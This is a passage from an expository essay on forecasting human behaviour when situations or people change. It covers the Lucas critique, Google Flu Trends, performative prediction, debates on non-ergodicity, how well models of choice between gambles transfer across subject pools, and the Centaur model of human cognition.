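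Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses evolution to question the assumption itself. Evolution is a physical process that produced people who talk. If producing such beings is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds the first easier to believe. The argument counts against the original paper's broadest claim, that creating human-like minds is intractable. It counts less against the claim about learning from data, because evolution never had to match a given record of behaviour.

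### What a valid proof would have to show

A proof about people would first need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and a mathematical description of the distribution it comes from. Guerzhoy argues that this description would have to include structure that rules out most of the distributions in the current proof. For instance, the moves in a record of human chess games follow the rules of chess.

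The proof would then have to account for inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no method is best across all possible problems, but a method can suit one kind of problem well, as convolutional networks suit photographs. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates human behaviour. A "learner" with that program built in would succeed without any data. Nobody knows how to write such a program, but its existence means that no proof can rule out every method for one fixed human distribution.

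A valid proof would therefore have to cover many possible human populations, all consistent with what an engineer could know in advance, and show that no efficient method can learn from samples how the real population behaves. It could do so by showing that an efficient method would also solve a problem known to be hard. But the samples would have to be records of things people might plausibly do.

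## Forecasts that fail when people change

Dr Ingenia's samples came from a fixed distribution, but real forecasters have to worry that the people they sampled will change afterwards, especially when a government has just changed its policy or an epidemic has arrived.

### The Lucas critique

In many countries, unemployment was lower in years when prices rose faster, a relation economists call the Phillips curve. The large econometric models of the 1960s and 1970s included it, and simulations with these models implied that a government could keep unemployment low for good by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such simulations give no useful information about the effects of a new policy, however well the models fit the past.

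In his example, each producer sees only the price in their own market. Suppose a baker finds that she can charge more for bread. Customers may want more bread, in which case she should bake more. But if all prices are rising, including her costs, baking more would gain her nothing. She can't tell which it is, so she attributes part of any unexpected rise to demand for bread and bakes somewhat more. Across the whole economy, this gives

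output − normal output = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose the slope s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for twenty years. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist with those twenty years of data will find a stable relation between inflation and output. The government then raises inflation to 4% permanently. Once producers expect 4%, output returns to normal, and going back to 2% would push it 1% below normal. s can change too. If policy makes the general price level more erratic, the baker has less reason to think a higher bread price reflects demand for bread. In Lucas's formula, if the variances of general and market-specific prices start out equal, tripling the variance of the general price level halves s.

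Whether people's responses changed here depends on what the economist recorded, as with the commuter's raincoat. If the record contains only actual inflation, producers now respond differently to the same 4%. If it also contains expected inflation, they follow the same rule as before, but in a situation missing from the old data. Lucas's remedy uses the second description. The economist works out how people form expectations and uses that to predict their behaviour under the new policy. Lucas thought this could work for policies that follow an announced and well-understood rule. After a series of unannounced decisions, an outside observer doesn't know what people expect and so can't predict their response. A later section covers the claim that simulated people based on language models escape the critique.

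A policy's effect can depend heavily on what people expect. Economists had estimated the effect of a US tax credit for investment as if firms expected every change in it to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to invest now. Lucas considered a credit that is available for an average of one year and then absent for an average of five. By his calculation, switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied.

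Lucas did not object to using the models for short-term forecasts. Forecasters regularly corrected these forecasts by the average of recent errors, which works as long as behaviour drifts slowly. Some relations outlast a change of policy. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve adopted a new policy to bring down inflation. Olivier Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence that the new policy directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. The critique therefore gives a reason to expect such relations to break, but doesn't predict when.

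### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness, which official figures usually reported about two weeks late. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 official data points. Some terms matched only because they were popular in winter, and the engineers removed the obvious ones, such as searches about high-school basketball. The system completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

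The engineers revised the system that year. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and at one point in the 2012–13 season they were more than double the official figure. A simple projection from old official figures would have reduced the average error by about a third. Combining that projection with the search data would have reduced it by about half, so the searches contained useful information.

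Outsiders can't be sure what went wrong, because Google never published the 45 search terms it used. Alarming news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, but that doesn't easily explain two years of errors. Google had also changed its search page. It announced in 2011 that it was suggesting further searches, and in 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, correlated closely with the system's errors.

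In 2009 the situations had changed, because people caught flu at an unusual time of year. In 2011–13 people's responses probably changed as well, since someone with the same cough now searched about flu more often. If the record had included what the search page displayed, the second change would also count as a new situation. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) point out in *Twitter* that such problems are not inherent to forecasting from big data. Regular recalibration against the official figures would have removed much of the error.

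### Electricity and groceries in the 2020 pandemic

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested several ways of predicting France's electricity demand before and during the country's first lockdown, which began in March 2020. The standard model used the calendar, the temperature and recent demand, and was trained on almost eight years of data. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

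| Forecast | Before lockdown | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Standard model, treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Adjusted using Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Adjusted using new French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted mix of twelve forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Italy locked down a week before France, so its data showed how French demand might change before any French data could. On the first two days, the forecast based on Italian data had an error about a third smaller than the standard model's, but it became worse than the standard model later, when Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. Demand on every day of the week had come to resemble Saturday demand. The Saturday forecast predicted too little demand and was poor by itself, but it improved the combined forecast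 in the first month because the other forecasts predicted too much.

For the same date and temperature, people used less electricity than before, so their response to the model's inputs had changed. If the inputs had also included stay-at-home orders, the change would have counted as a new situation, one that appeared in the Italian data but not in the French data.

Both situations and responses changed at the grocery delivery company Instacart, whose model predicted whether a product would be available in a particular shop. According to Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, the model's measured accuracy fell from 93% to 61% after mid-March, when customers began to stockpile toilet paper, eggs and other goods. Instacart also blames disrupted supply chains and labour shortages. Its engineers had been training the model on several weeks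 of data and switched to at most ten days, which gave them a smaller but more recent sample. By June, accuracy had risen to about 85%.

### When the forecast changes the behaviour

A forecast can also affect the behaviour it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges borrowers more interest if it predicts that they may default, which makes them more likely to default. The borrowers may respond to high interest as they always have, but the bank has changed their situation.

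The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data. Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank charged them no extra interest, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the default rate. A forecast of 6% leads to a default rate of 8.4%. The bank retrains and predicts 8.4%, which leads to 9.36%, and further rounds bring the forecast and the default rate to 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the behaviour it causes. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points instead, retraining would raise the forecast from 6% to 13.2%, then 21.8%, then 32.2%, and so on until everyone defaulted.

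Retraining can also make a forecast alternate forever between two predictions. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app gives at least a 50% chance of a jam, and otherwise all take it and cause one. If the app predicts a jam, the road stays clear. After retraining on that result, the app predicts a clear road, and the drivers cause a jam.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

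ε × β/γ < 1

Here ε limits how far the distribution of behaviour can move for each unit of change in the model. β limits how quickly the slope of the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises, can change, and γ is the minimum amount the loss curves. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if εβ/γ is below 1. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that each one-point change in predicted risk changes the true rate by less than one point. The theorem doesn't cover the drivers, because a tiny change in the forecast can make them all switch at once.

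A stable model is not always the most accurate one. In a version of the paper's coin-toss example, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it leads to a true chance of 75%. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance only to 77%, yet its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast), because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

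A 2023 survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*, lists extensions of the theorem to several competing forecasters and to people who lose trust in a forecast after it has been wrong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that suitably constrained retraining can settle even when feedback is strong, as long as the outcome also depends on something the model does not influence. In some cases, two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate how strong the feedback is. The bank's forecasts rose by 2.4 points and then by 0.96, which is 0.4 times as much, so an analyst could calculate the final forecast of 10% without retraining again.

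The original theorem requires a given model to produce the same distribution of behaviour whenever someone uses it. People may react to forecasts, but the way they react must not change.

### The argument from non-ergodicity

Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Smith, a philosopher, think the problem is much more general. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that no machine can equal human intelligence, because intelligence is a capability of a complex system and nobody can model such systems well enough mathematically. They restated the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), centring it on a property called ergodicity.

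A process is *ergodic* if the average over one sufficiently long run equals the average over all possible runs. In symbols, for any quantity f that one might measure,

(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n → E[f] as n grows

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the successive states of one run and E[f] is the average over all possible runs. Rolling a fair die is ergodic, because one person who rolls it 6,000 times gets about as many sixes as 6,000 people who roll it once each.

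A gamble from the physicist Ole Peters is an example of a non-ergodic process. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets each factor about equally often, and 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9, so they lose 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. If four players start with $100 and each gets a different one of the four possible two-round sequences, one ends with $225, two with $90 and one with $36. Their average wealth rises to $110.25, but three of them lose money. After 100 rounds, the typical player has 52 cents, while a few extremely lucky players raise the expected average to about $13,150.

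Landgrebe and Smith connect these failures to learning theory's assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so new cases will always include some that the old distribution lacked. On this view, no sample of human behaviour is adequate, whatever its size.

### Does non-ergodic mean unpredictable?

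The gamble is easy to learn. After watching one player for 1,000 rounds, a forecaster would know both factors and roughly how often each occurs, and could calculate the odds for any later round. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example is simple and does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But then their argument depends on that lack of regularity, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish.

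Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, describe a process that produces either only zeros or only ones, each with probability one half. It is non-ergodic because the average over one run is 0 or 1, while the average over all runs is one half. Yet anyone who has seen the first digit can predict all the others. More generally, a non-ergodic process whose probabilities do not change over time is a mixture of ergodic ones, and each run stays within one of them. Shalizi and Kontorovich prove that a learner that can predict every process in a class can also predict mixtures of them with no more data, because it only has to predict how the run it has observed will continue. Some people take up cycling for life and others never do, so the average over all commuters may describe neither group, but each person's behaviour may still be easy to predict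 from their own log.

This doesn't fully answer Landgrebe and Smith, who also say that complex systems evolve and have no fixed set of possible states. The difficulty is then the missing support discussed in the first section, and they are right that it removes the statistical guarantee. But the two-worlds argument showed only that a learner facing new situations will do badly in at least one of two imagined worlds. It didn't show which one people live in. To show that prediction must fail, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that people's responses to new situations are unrelated to anything in the record, or related to it only by rules that nobody can learn.

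The cases above suggest that some changes in behaviour can be predicted. The French lockdown was unlike anything in the training data, yet even the unadjusted model was off by less than 5% on average, and adding one week of Italian data helped. The baker changes her behaviour when policy changes, but she follows a rule that an economist can model. If a hundred of the commuter's neighbours bought raincoats and most of them then began to cycle in the rain, an analyst could predict that she would do the same, even though there was no sign of it in her own log. These cases don't prove that every change follows a learnable rule, and the forecasts did get worse.

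How good a forecast must be depends on its use. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, accept that machines can partially emulate complex systems, as in weather forecasting. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that their argument shows at most that today's mathematics cannot provide perfect models. Rapaport adds that an intelligent machine may not need perfect models, since people also drive imperfectly.

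Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, distinguishes building a realistic model of hurricanes in general from predicting where a particular hurricane will land. A machine could likewise have human-level intelligence without copying any particular person. The distinction helps engineers more than forecasters, who have to predict what particular people will do.

Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains, unlike machines, can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. But each person has had only a finite amount of experience, so if brains can do this, finite experience combined with a suitable inductive bias can be enough. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and accept that this ability is physical. They deny only that anyone could obtain a model that reproduces it.

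### Networks, simulated brains and benchmarks

One objection to their view relies on the *universal approximation theorem*, which states that a sufficiently large neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem gives no method for finding the right network from finite data, and that it assumes a fixed function and region, whereas people's situations keep changing. This answer is sound, since the sine function and the polynomial in the first section were almost identical over the training range but very different outside it.

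Another objection is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer can in principle simulate any finite physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of this principle for quantum computers. Landgrebe and Smith reply that it is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, as well as the brain's surroundings. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. Simulating so many particles is a real practical difficulty, but weather forecasters make predictions without tracking every molecule. The point about a single course of events is a stronger objection to forecasting than to human-level AI, since a human life is also only one course of events.

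Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the benchmarks cited as evidence of general ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests these had been in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a faulty test doesn't show that an ability is missing, but they expect machines to fail on material absent from their training data.

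OpenAI's AI could not have memorised its October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because nobody had found one before. However, a proof remains correct whatever people do next, so the refutation is little evidence that a machine could predict how bakers will respond to an unfamiliar inflation policy.

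## Predicting choices between gambles for new people and new gambles

When an economic forecast fails, it can be hard to tell whether people changed or only their situation did. Experiments with gambles make this easier, because researchers can offer the same gambles to different people, or different gambles to the same people. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments for decades, and they have precise theories whose predictions can be compared with those of machine learning models.

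### Two theories and one gamble

Suppose a gamble pays $100 with 10% probability and nothing otherwise, so its average payoff is $10. A person's *certainty equivalent* for the gamble is the guaranteed payment they would find exactly as good.

According to *expected utility theory*, people weight the utility of each prize (how much it is worth to them) by the prize's probability. If utility is the square root of the prize, $100 has a utility of 10, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1. A sure $1 also has a utility of 1, so the gamble's certainty equivalent is $1. The square root is the prize raised to the power of 1/2. To fit the theory to data, an economist chooses the exponent that best matches people's answers.

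*Cumulative prospect theory* also allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. In one common version, a probability p of winning the larger prize counts as

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a probability of 10% counts as 25%. If utility is still the square root, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 units of utility, and its certainty equivalent is 2.5², or $6.25. A probability of 90% counts as only 75%, so the same person overrates long shots and underrates near-certainties. The four adjustable numbers in this version are δ, γ, an exponent for gains and another for losses.

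### Thirteen thousand problems

A neural network has no built-in theory of risk, so it needs many more examples, and for a long time few were available. A 2015 prediction contest used choices by 446 people in laboratories at two Israeli universities, but these choices covered only 150 pairs of gambles. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, confirmed earlier findings that a network trained only on these data memorises them and predicts other data badly.

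Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, introduced a much larger dataset, with over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 problems. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used this dataset, now known as choices13k, to search for new theories with neural networks. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that, given all the data, a network without theoretical constraints predicted choices better than every existing psychological theory. One commentator suggested that scientists could outsource theory-making to such algorithms.

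Thomas and colleagues then tested whether networks trained on one dataset could predict choices in the other. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in predicting what share of people chose a given gamble. None of the test problems were in the networks' training data.

| Training data | Error on laboratory problems | Error on online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7.3 | 16.6 |
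| Online (choices13k) | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Online, after pre-training on a theory's predictions | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Laboratory, with noise added to the predictions | 12.0 | 12.4 |

On laboratory problems, the network trained on choices13k had almost twice the error of the laboratory network, even though its training set contained about a hundred times as many problems. It did well on new online problems, so it was not overfitting in the usual sense.

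The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. A gamble *dominates* another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. Usually, between 84% and 100% of people in the laboratory chose the dominating gamble, compared with between 62% and 97% online. Online participants may have been less careful, so Thomas and colleagues adjusted the laboratory network's predictions to allow for this. Their best fit assumed that about 28% of online participants guessed and that the rest chose less consistently than people in the laboratory. If the network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, this adjustment lowers the figure to about 76%.

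The adjustment removed most of the laboratory network's extra error on online problems. But the researchers estimated the size of the adjustment from the online data, so it explains the extra error without showing how anyone could have predicted it. The two studies also differed in their participants and gambles. Because few problems appeared in both studies, Thomas and colleagues had to compare the two networks' predictions for the same gambles instead of the two groups' actual choices.

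### Forty-four groups of people

Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei, Annie Liang and Chaofeng Wu found a way to study the effects of new people and new gambles separately. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews et al., 2023) describes the method, and *Computational Methods in Economics* (Wu, 2026) presents the latest version of this joint work. The data are certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants, or *subject pools*, in 14 published papers. One of the papers, which covers 30 countries, supplies 30 of the pools.

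Each pool is a *domain*, which here means a set of data with its own distribution. For each of the 44 × 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs of pools, the researchers fitted a method to the first pool and used it to predict the answers in the second. The method's *transfer error* is the typical difference, in dollars, between its predictions and the certainty equivalents that people in the second pool reported.

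Some pools are harder to predict than others because their members disagree more about the same gamble. The researchers therefore also divided each transfer error by the lowest error of any of their methods fitted directly to the second pool. This ratio is the *normalised transfer error* (called the transfer shortfall in the 2026 version). If a transferred method is off by $12 and the best directly fitted one by $4, the ratio is 3. A value of 1 means that using data from other people did not increase the error.

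A *forecast interval* is a range that should contain the error for a pool that nobody has observed yet. To build one, the researchers sorted the 1,892 errors and took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This contains 90% of the observed errors, but the guarantee for a new pool is slightly weaker because the list lacks any errors that involve that pool. For n observed pools and r training pools, the probability that the interval contains the new error is at least

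0.9 × (n − r)/(n + 1) = 0.9 × 43/45 = 86%

The guarantee requires only that the new pool come from the same source as the 44 observed pools, just as the bounds in the first section required new cases to come from the same source as the old. It holds regardless of how people value gambles or how the prediction method works.

The comparison included expected utility, several versions of prospect theory, and two flexible machine learning methods. A *random forest* sorts gambles into groups with yes/no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $50, and predicts the average answer in each group. It does this many times on resampled data and averages the predictions. *Kernel regression* predicts mostly from similar gambles in the training data.

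The flexible methods did slightly better at predicting new answers from the same pool. Each had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, the full version of prospect theory had a 6% higher error than the random forest, and expected utility had a 21% higher error. This agrees with *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025), which reports that economic models came close to the accuracy of flexible algorithms in several earlier studies of single datasets.

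The theories had the advantage when predicting one pool from another, as these 86% forecast intervals show.

| Method | Transfer error | Normalised transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.56–$16.41 | 1.04–2.14 |
| Prospect theory (four parameters) | $2.46–$15.99 | 1.02–2.62 |
| Random forest | $2.71–$31.39 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75–$33.62 | 1.02–5.33 |

All four methods sometimes transfer almost perfectly, but the flexible ones can fail much more badly. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much. In its worst case, its error was more than 32 times as large as prospect theory's. An analyst who had tested the methods only within one pool would have chosen the random forest, with no warning that it could fail this badly.

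### New people or new gambles?

One possible explanation is that flexible methods learn the quirks of particular people. Suppose the members of one pool like gambles whose prizes contain an 8. A random forest could learn this, which would improve its predictions within the pool and worsen them elsewhere. The theories have no parameter for digits, so they could not fit this preference.

The study of 30 countries lets us test whether quirks of particular people were the main problem. People valued the same 28 gambles in 29 of its samples, and 24 of these in the remaining one. The intervals for the transfer error between countries were practically the same for all methods, and the normalised errors of prospect theory and the random forest were much closer to each other than before. If quirks of particular people were the main problem, the random forest should still have transferred worse.

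The researchers then reversed the test, keeping the people the same and changing the gambles. They combined the answers from all 30 countries and treated each of the 24 shared gambles as a domain, so that each method learned from one gamble and predicted another. The theories predicted better, by an even wider margin than in the original comparison. A random forest that learns from a single gamble can only make the same prediction every time, which makes this an extreme test. But the theories also transferred better when the methods learned from three or five gambles.

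The gamble at the start of this section shows why. Suppose it is the only one in the training data, and people value it at $1. A decision tree, the building block of a random forest, fits this perfectly by predicting $1 for every gamble. Expected utility also fits it perfectly if utility is the square root of the prize. For a new gamble that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, expected utility predicts (0.1 × √20 + 0.9 × √10)², or about $10.85. The tree still predicts $1, although the gamble pays at least $10. If the new domain instead contained the old gamble and people who valued it at $2, both methods would predict $1 and be equally wrong.

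The theories have an advantage when the gambles change (covariate shift and missing support), but not when people respond differently to the same gambles (concept shift). The researchers could predict fairly well how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory using only the gambles in each pair of pools, without people's answers. Three of the pools were especially poor training data because their gambles all had the same two prizes and differed only in the probabilities. After training on one of these, the random forest had on average about 5.5 times the error of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times for the other training pools.

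So the theories and the flexible methods differ mainly in how well they predict choices between new gambles. Both can also go wrong when predicting the choices of new people, and the comparison between countries comes from a single study. In Thomas and colleagues' work, behaviour seems to have differed a lot between the laboratory and the website, and neither expected utility nor prospect theory predicts how many participants will guess.

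Being less flexible doesn't fully explain the theories' advantage either. With only four parameters, prospect theory can approximate many different ways to value gambles with two prizes. But its parameters describe how people treat prizes and probabilities in general, so an answer about one gamble also changes the predictions for all the others.

### Learning from several domains at once

Machine learning researchers have tried to get similar benefits without a theory of the subject. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation*, which uses training data from several domains to look for features that predict the outcome the same way in all of them.

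One illustration of invariant risk minimisation used coloured images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into low and high. A digit's colour indicated the right answer 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, while its shape indicated it 75% of the time in both. Ordinary training on the combined data favours colour, which was right about 85% of the time there but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Invariant risk minimisation adds a penalty whenever rescaling the network's output would reduce the error in one of the training domains. A network that relies on colour incurs this penalty because its output should be scaled up more in the domain where colour is right more often, whereas a network that relies on shape does not, because shape is right equally often in both.

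In 2020 two of the method's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, published DomainBed, a set of tests for methods of this kind. It contains seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. Each method is trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. When they used the same kind of network for every method and put the same effort into tuning each one's settings, no method beat ordinary training on the combined data by more than about one percentage point on average.

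They also stressed that results depend on how researchers choose a method's settings, which they must do without using the new domain. Wu describes the same difficulty with gambles. The flexible methods transferred worse when their settings were chosen by how well they predicted within the training pool than when the settings were left at their defaults.

Some later techniques, such as averaging a network's weights over the course of training, have done better than ordinary training on the DomainBed images, but they offer no guarantee for an arbitrary new domain. The 2026 comparison of gambles did not include invariant risk minimisation, so its value there is unknown. It could stop a learner from relying on the quirks of one pool, but this was not the main problem with the gambles. A feature that works the same way in every training pool may still not show how people value prizes outside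 the range of the data. Training on three pools instead of one narrowed the random forest's interval considerably, probably because three pools cover more kinds of gambles.

### Combining theory and learning

A flexible machine-learning model can also start from a theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which teams had 210 choice problems for training and had to predict how people would choose in 60 new ones. The organisers published the new problems and people's choices only after the deadline.

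The winning team's machine learning algorithm received two kinds of theoretical input besides the description of each gamble. One was features that psychologists consider important, such as which gamble is more likely to give the better outcome. The other was the numerical prediction of BEAST, a psychological model in which people respond mainly to average payoffs and to the probability of regretting their choice. Removing either kind of input made the predictions worse.

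The organisers measured a model's accuracy by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. For the winner, this number was about 24. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored about 15 and came 16th out of 20. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second with almost 23, which was not significantly worse than the winner. The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's, so most of the winner's accuracy may have come from the theory.

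The choice of theory affects how well the learner predicts. On new problems with known probabilities and no feedback, a random forest scored 16.8 with BEAST's predictions as an input, but at most 7.6 with prospect theory's. BEAST had an advantage because its parameters had been fitted to a wider range of problems. Plonsky and colleagues also applied their method to two datasets from economic games. In both, the hybrid predicted new games better than the theory it was based on, and in one it beat every entry in an earlier contest.

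A theory can also supply artificial training data. Bourgin and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a theory's predictions, then fine-tuned it on a small set of real choices, which gave the best results so far on two standard datasets. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* applies the same method to the prices of financial options, and its combined model did substantially better than either the economic model or a purely data-driven one. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) extends the method to gambles described in words, using 20,000 artificial choices labelled by BEAST. The section after next covers attempts to write theory into a language model's instructions.

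It is less certain whether such hybrids better predict the choices of new people. In the tests by Thomas and colleagues, pre-training on BEAST's predictions reduced the online network's error on laboratory problems from 13.9 to 11.7 points. But BEAST came from research on laboratory choices, so pre-training gave the network indirect information about the people it was tested on. BEAST alone had an error of 9.9 points on the same problems. Wu leaves the transfer of hybrids between the 44 pools to future work.

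### When the new domain is unlike the old ones

The 86% guarantee assumes that a new pool comes from the same distribution as the observed pools. This assumption can fail if researchers choose convenient places for their experiments, or if behaviour changes steadily over time. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a domain. Because 30 of the 44 pools come from one study, it is more reliable for another pool from a similar study than for one from an entirely new study. Treating each of the 14 papers as a single domain lowered the guarantee to 78%, though the flexible methods again transferred worse.

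Wu also shows what happens if the new pool may come from a different source. Suppose any kind of pool may be up to Γ times more or less common in the new source than in the old one. The researchers then widen the interval to allow for the worst case, and the guarantee becomes

0.9 × (n − r)/(n + Γ²)

With 44 pools, this is 81% for Γ = 2 and 56% for Γ = 5. The ranking of the methods is more robust than the intervals. For every value of Γ, the worst-case upper limit on the error was lower for prospect theory than for the random forest. But if the new source produces a kind of pool that the old one could not produce, no finite Γ is large enough, and the guarantee is lost.

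A change in economic policy may create such a case, as Lucas argued. Andrews and colleagues suggest that the method could still work if each domain were a past policy change, with data from before and after it. A forecaster could then measure how well the data from before each change predicted behaviour after it. This would require records of many policy changes, and the next change would have to resemble them.

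## Centaur, a model trained on 160 psychology experiments

Prospect theory can predict how people choose between gambles, but not how they learn from rewards or remember a list. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build one model, Centaur, that predicts behaviour in any psychology experiment researchers can describe in words.

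Centaur's training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, or about 178 choices per person. Many of the experiments are *bandit tasks*, in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs, as if between slot machines. Others involve memory, planning, learning categories, or gambles like those in the previous section. The researchers turned each participant's session into a text that starts with the instructions and then describes, trial by trial, what the person saw, which key they pressed, and what they got for it. The data leave out experiments that don't work as text, and most of the participants come from rich Western countries.

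The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers. Binz and colleagues left these numbers alone and added a small correction to each of the model's main computations. Where Llama multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W, Centaur computes

XW + αXL₁L₂

Here α sets the strength of the correction, L₁ has only eight columns, and L₂ has only eight rows. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together hold about 131,000. To make the participants' actual choices more probable, fine-tuning changed only the corrections, which amount to 0.15% of Llama's size. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting.

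### From new participants to new kinds of task

Binz and colleagues scored predictions by *negative log-likelihood*. If a model gave probability p to what the person actually did, the score for that choice is −ln p, and lower is better. A model that gave 90% to one actual choice and 40% to another would score 0.105 and 0.916. The average is 0.51, the same as for a model that gave 60% both times. A model that gave 50% to each of two options would score 0.69.

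The table lists four tests, starting with the one closest to the training data. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the tasks differ in how many answers are possible.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Changed task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
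| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first test, the researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the people in each experiment and had it predict the choices of the other 10%. Its score corresponds to assigning a probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Among the experiments that had a specialised model, Centaur beat that model in all but one.

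One test gave a new cover story to a task in which participants make two choices in a row to find a reward. It replaced the spaceships they take to foreign planets in Psych-101 with magic carpets. Another test changed the structure of a task, using a bandit task with three options called Maggie's farm. Psych-101 includes bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three. For these two tests, the specialised models kept the parameters that best fitted the most similar experiment in Psych-101. This worked badly on Maggie's farm, where guessing among the three options scores 1.10.

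For gambles, theories had transferred better than flexible methods, but those methods learned only from one or a few groups of people. Centaur was trained on 160 experiments and built on what Llama had learned from ordinary text. A three-option bandit also falls between cases that Psych-101 covers.

The logical reasoning test used questions based on the American law school admission test, and Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept all such studies out of Psych-101. Fine-tuning still helped, though Centaur's score of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of only 19% for the answer a participant gave, up from 15% for Llama. They had no specialised model for comparison because no experiment in the training data was similar enough to fit one. Centaur also did well on six further types of experiment outside its training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games. A version built on a Llama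 model with 8 billion parameters did well on experiments similar to its training data but was less reliable on new kinds of experiment.

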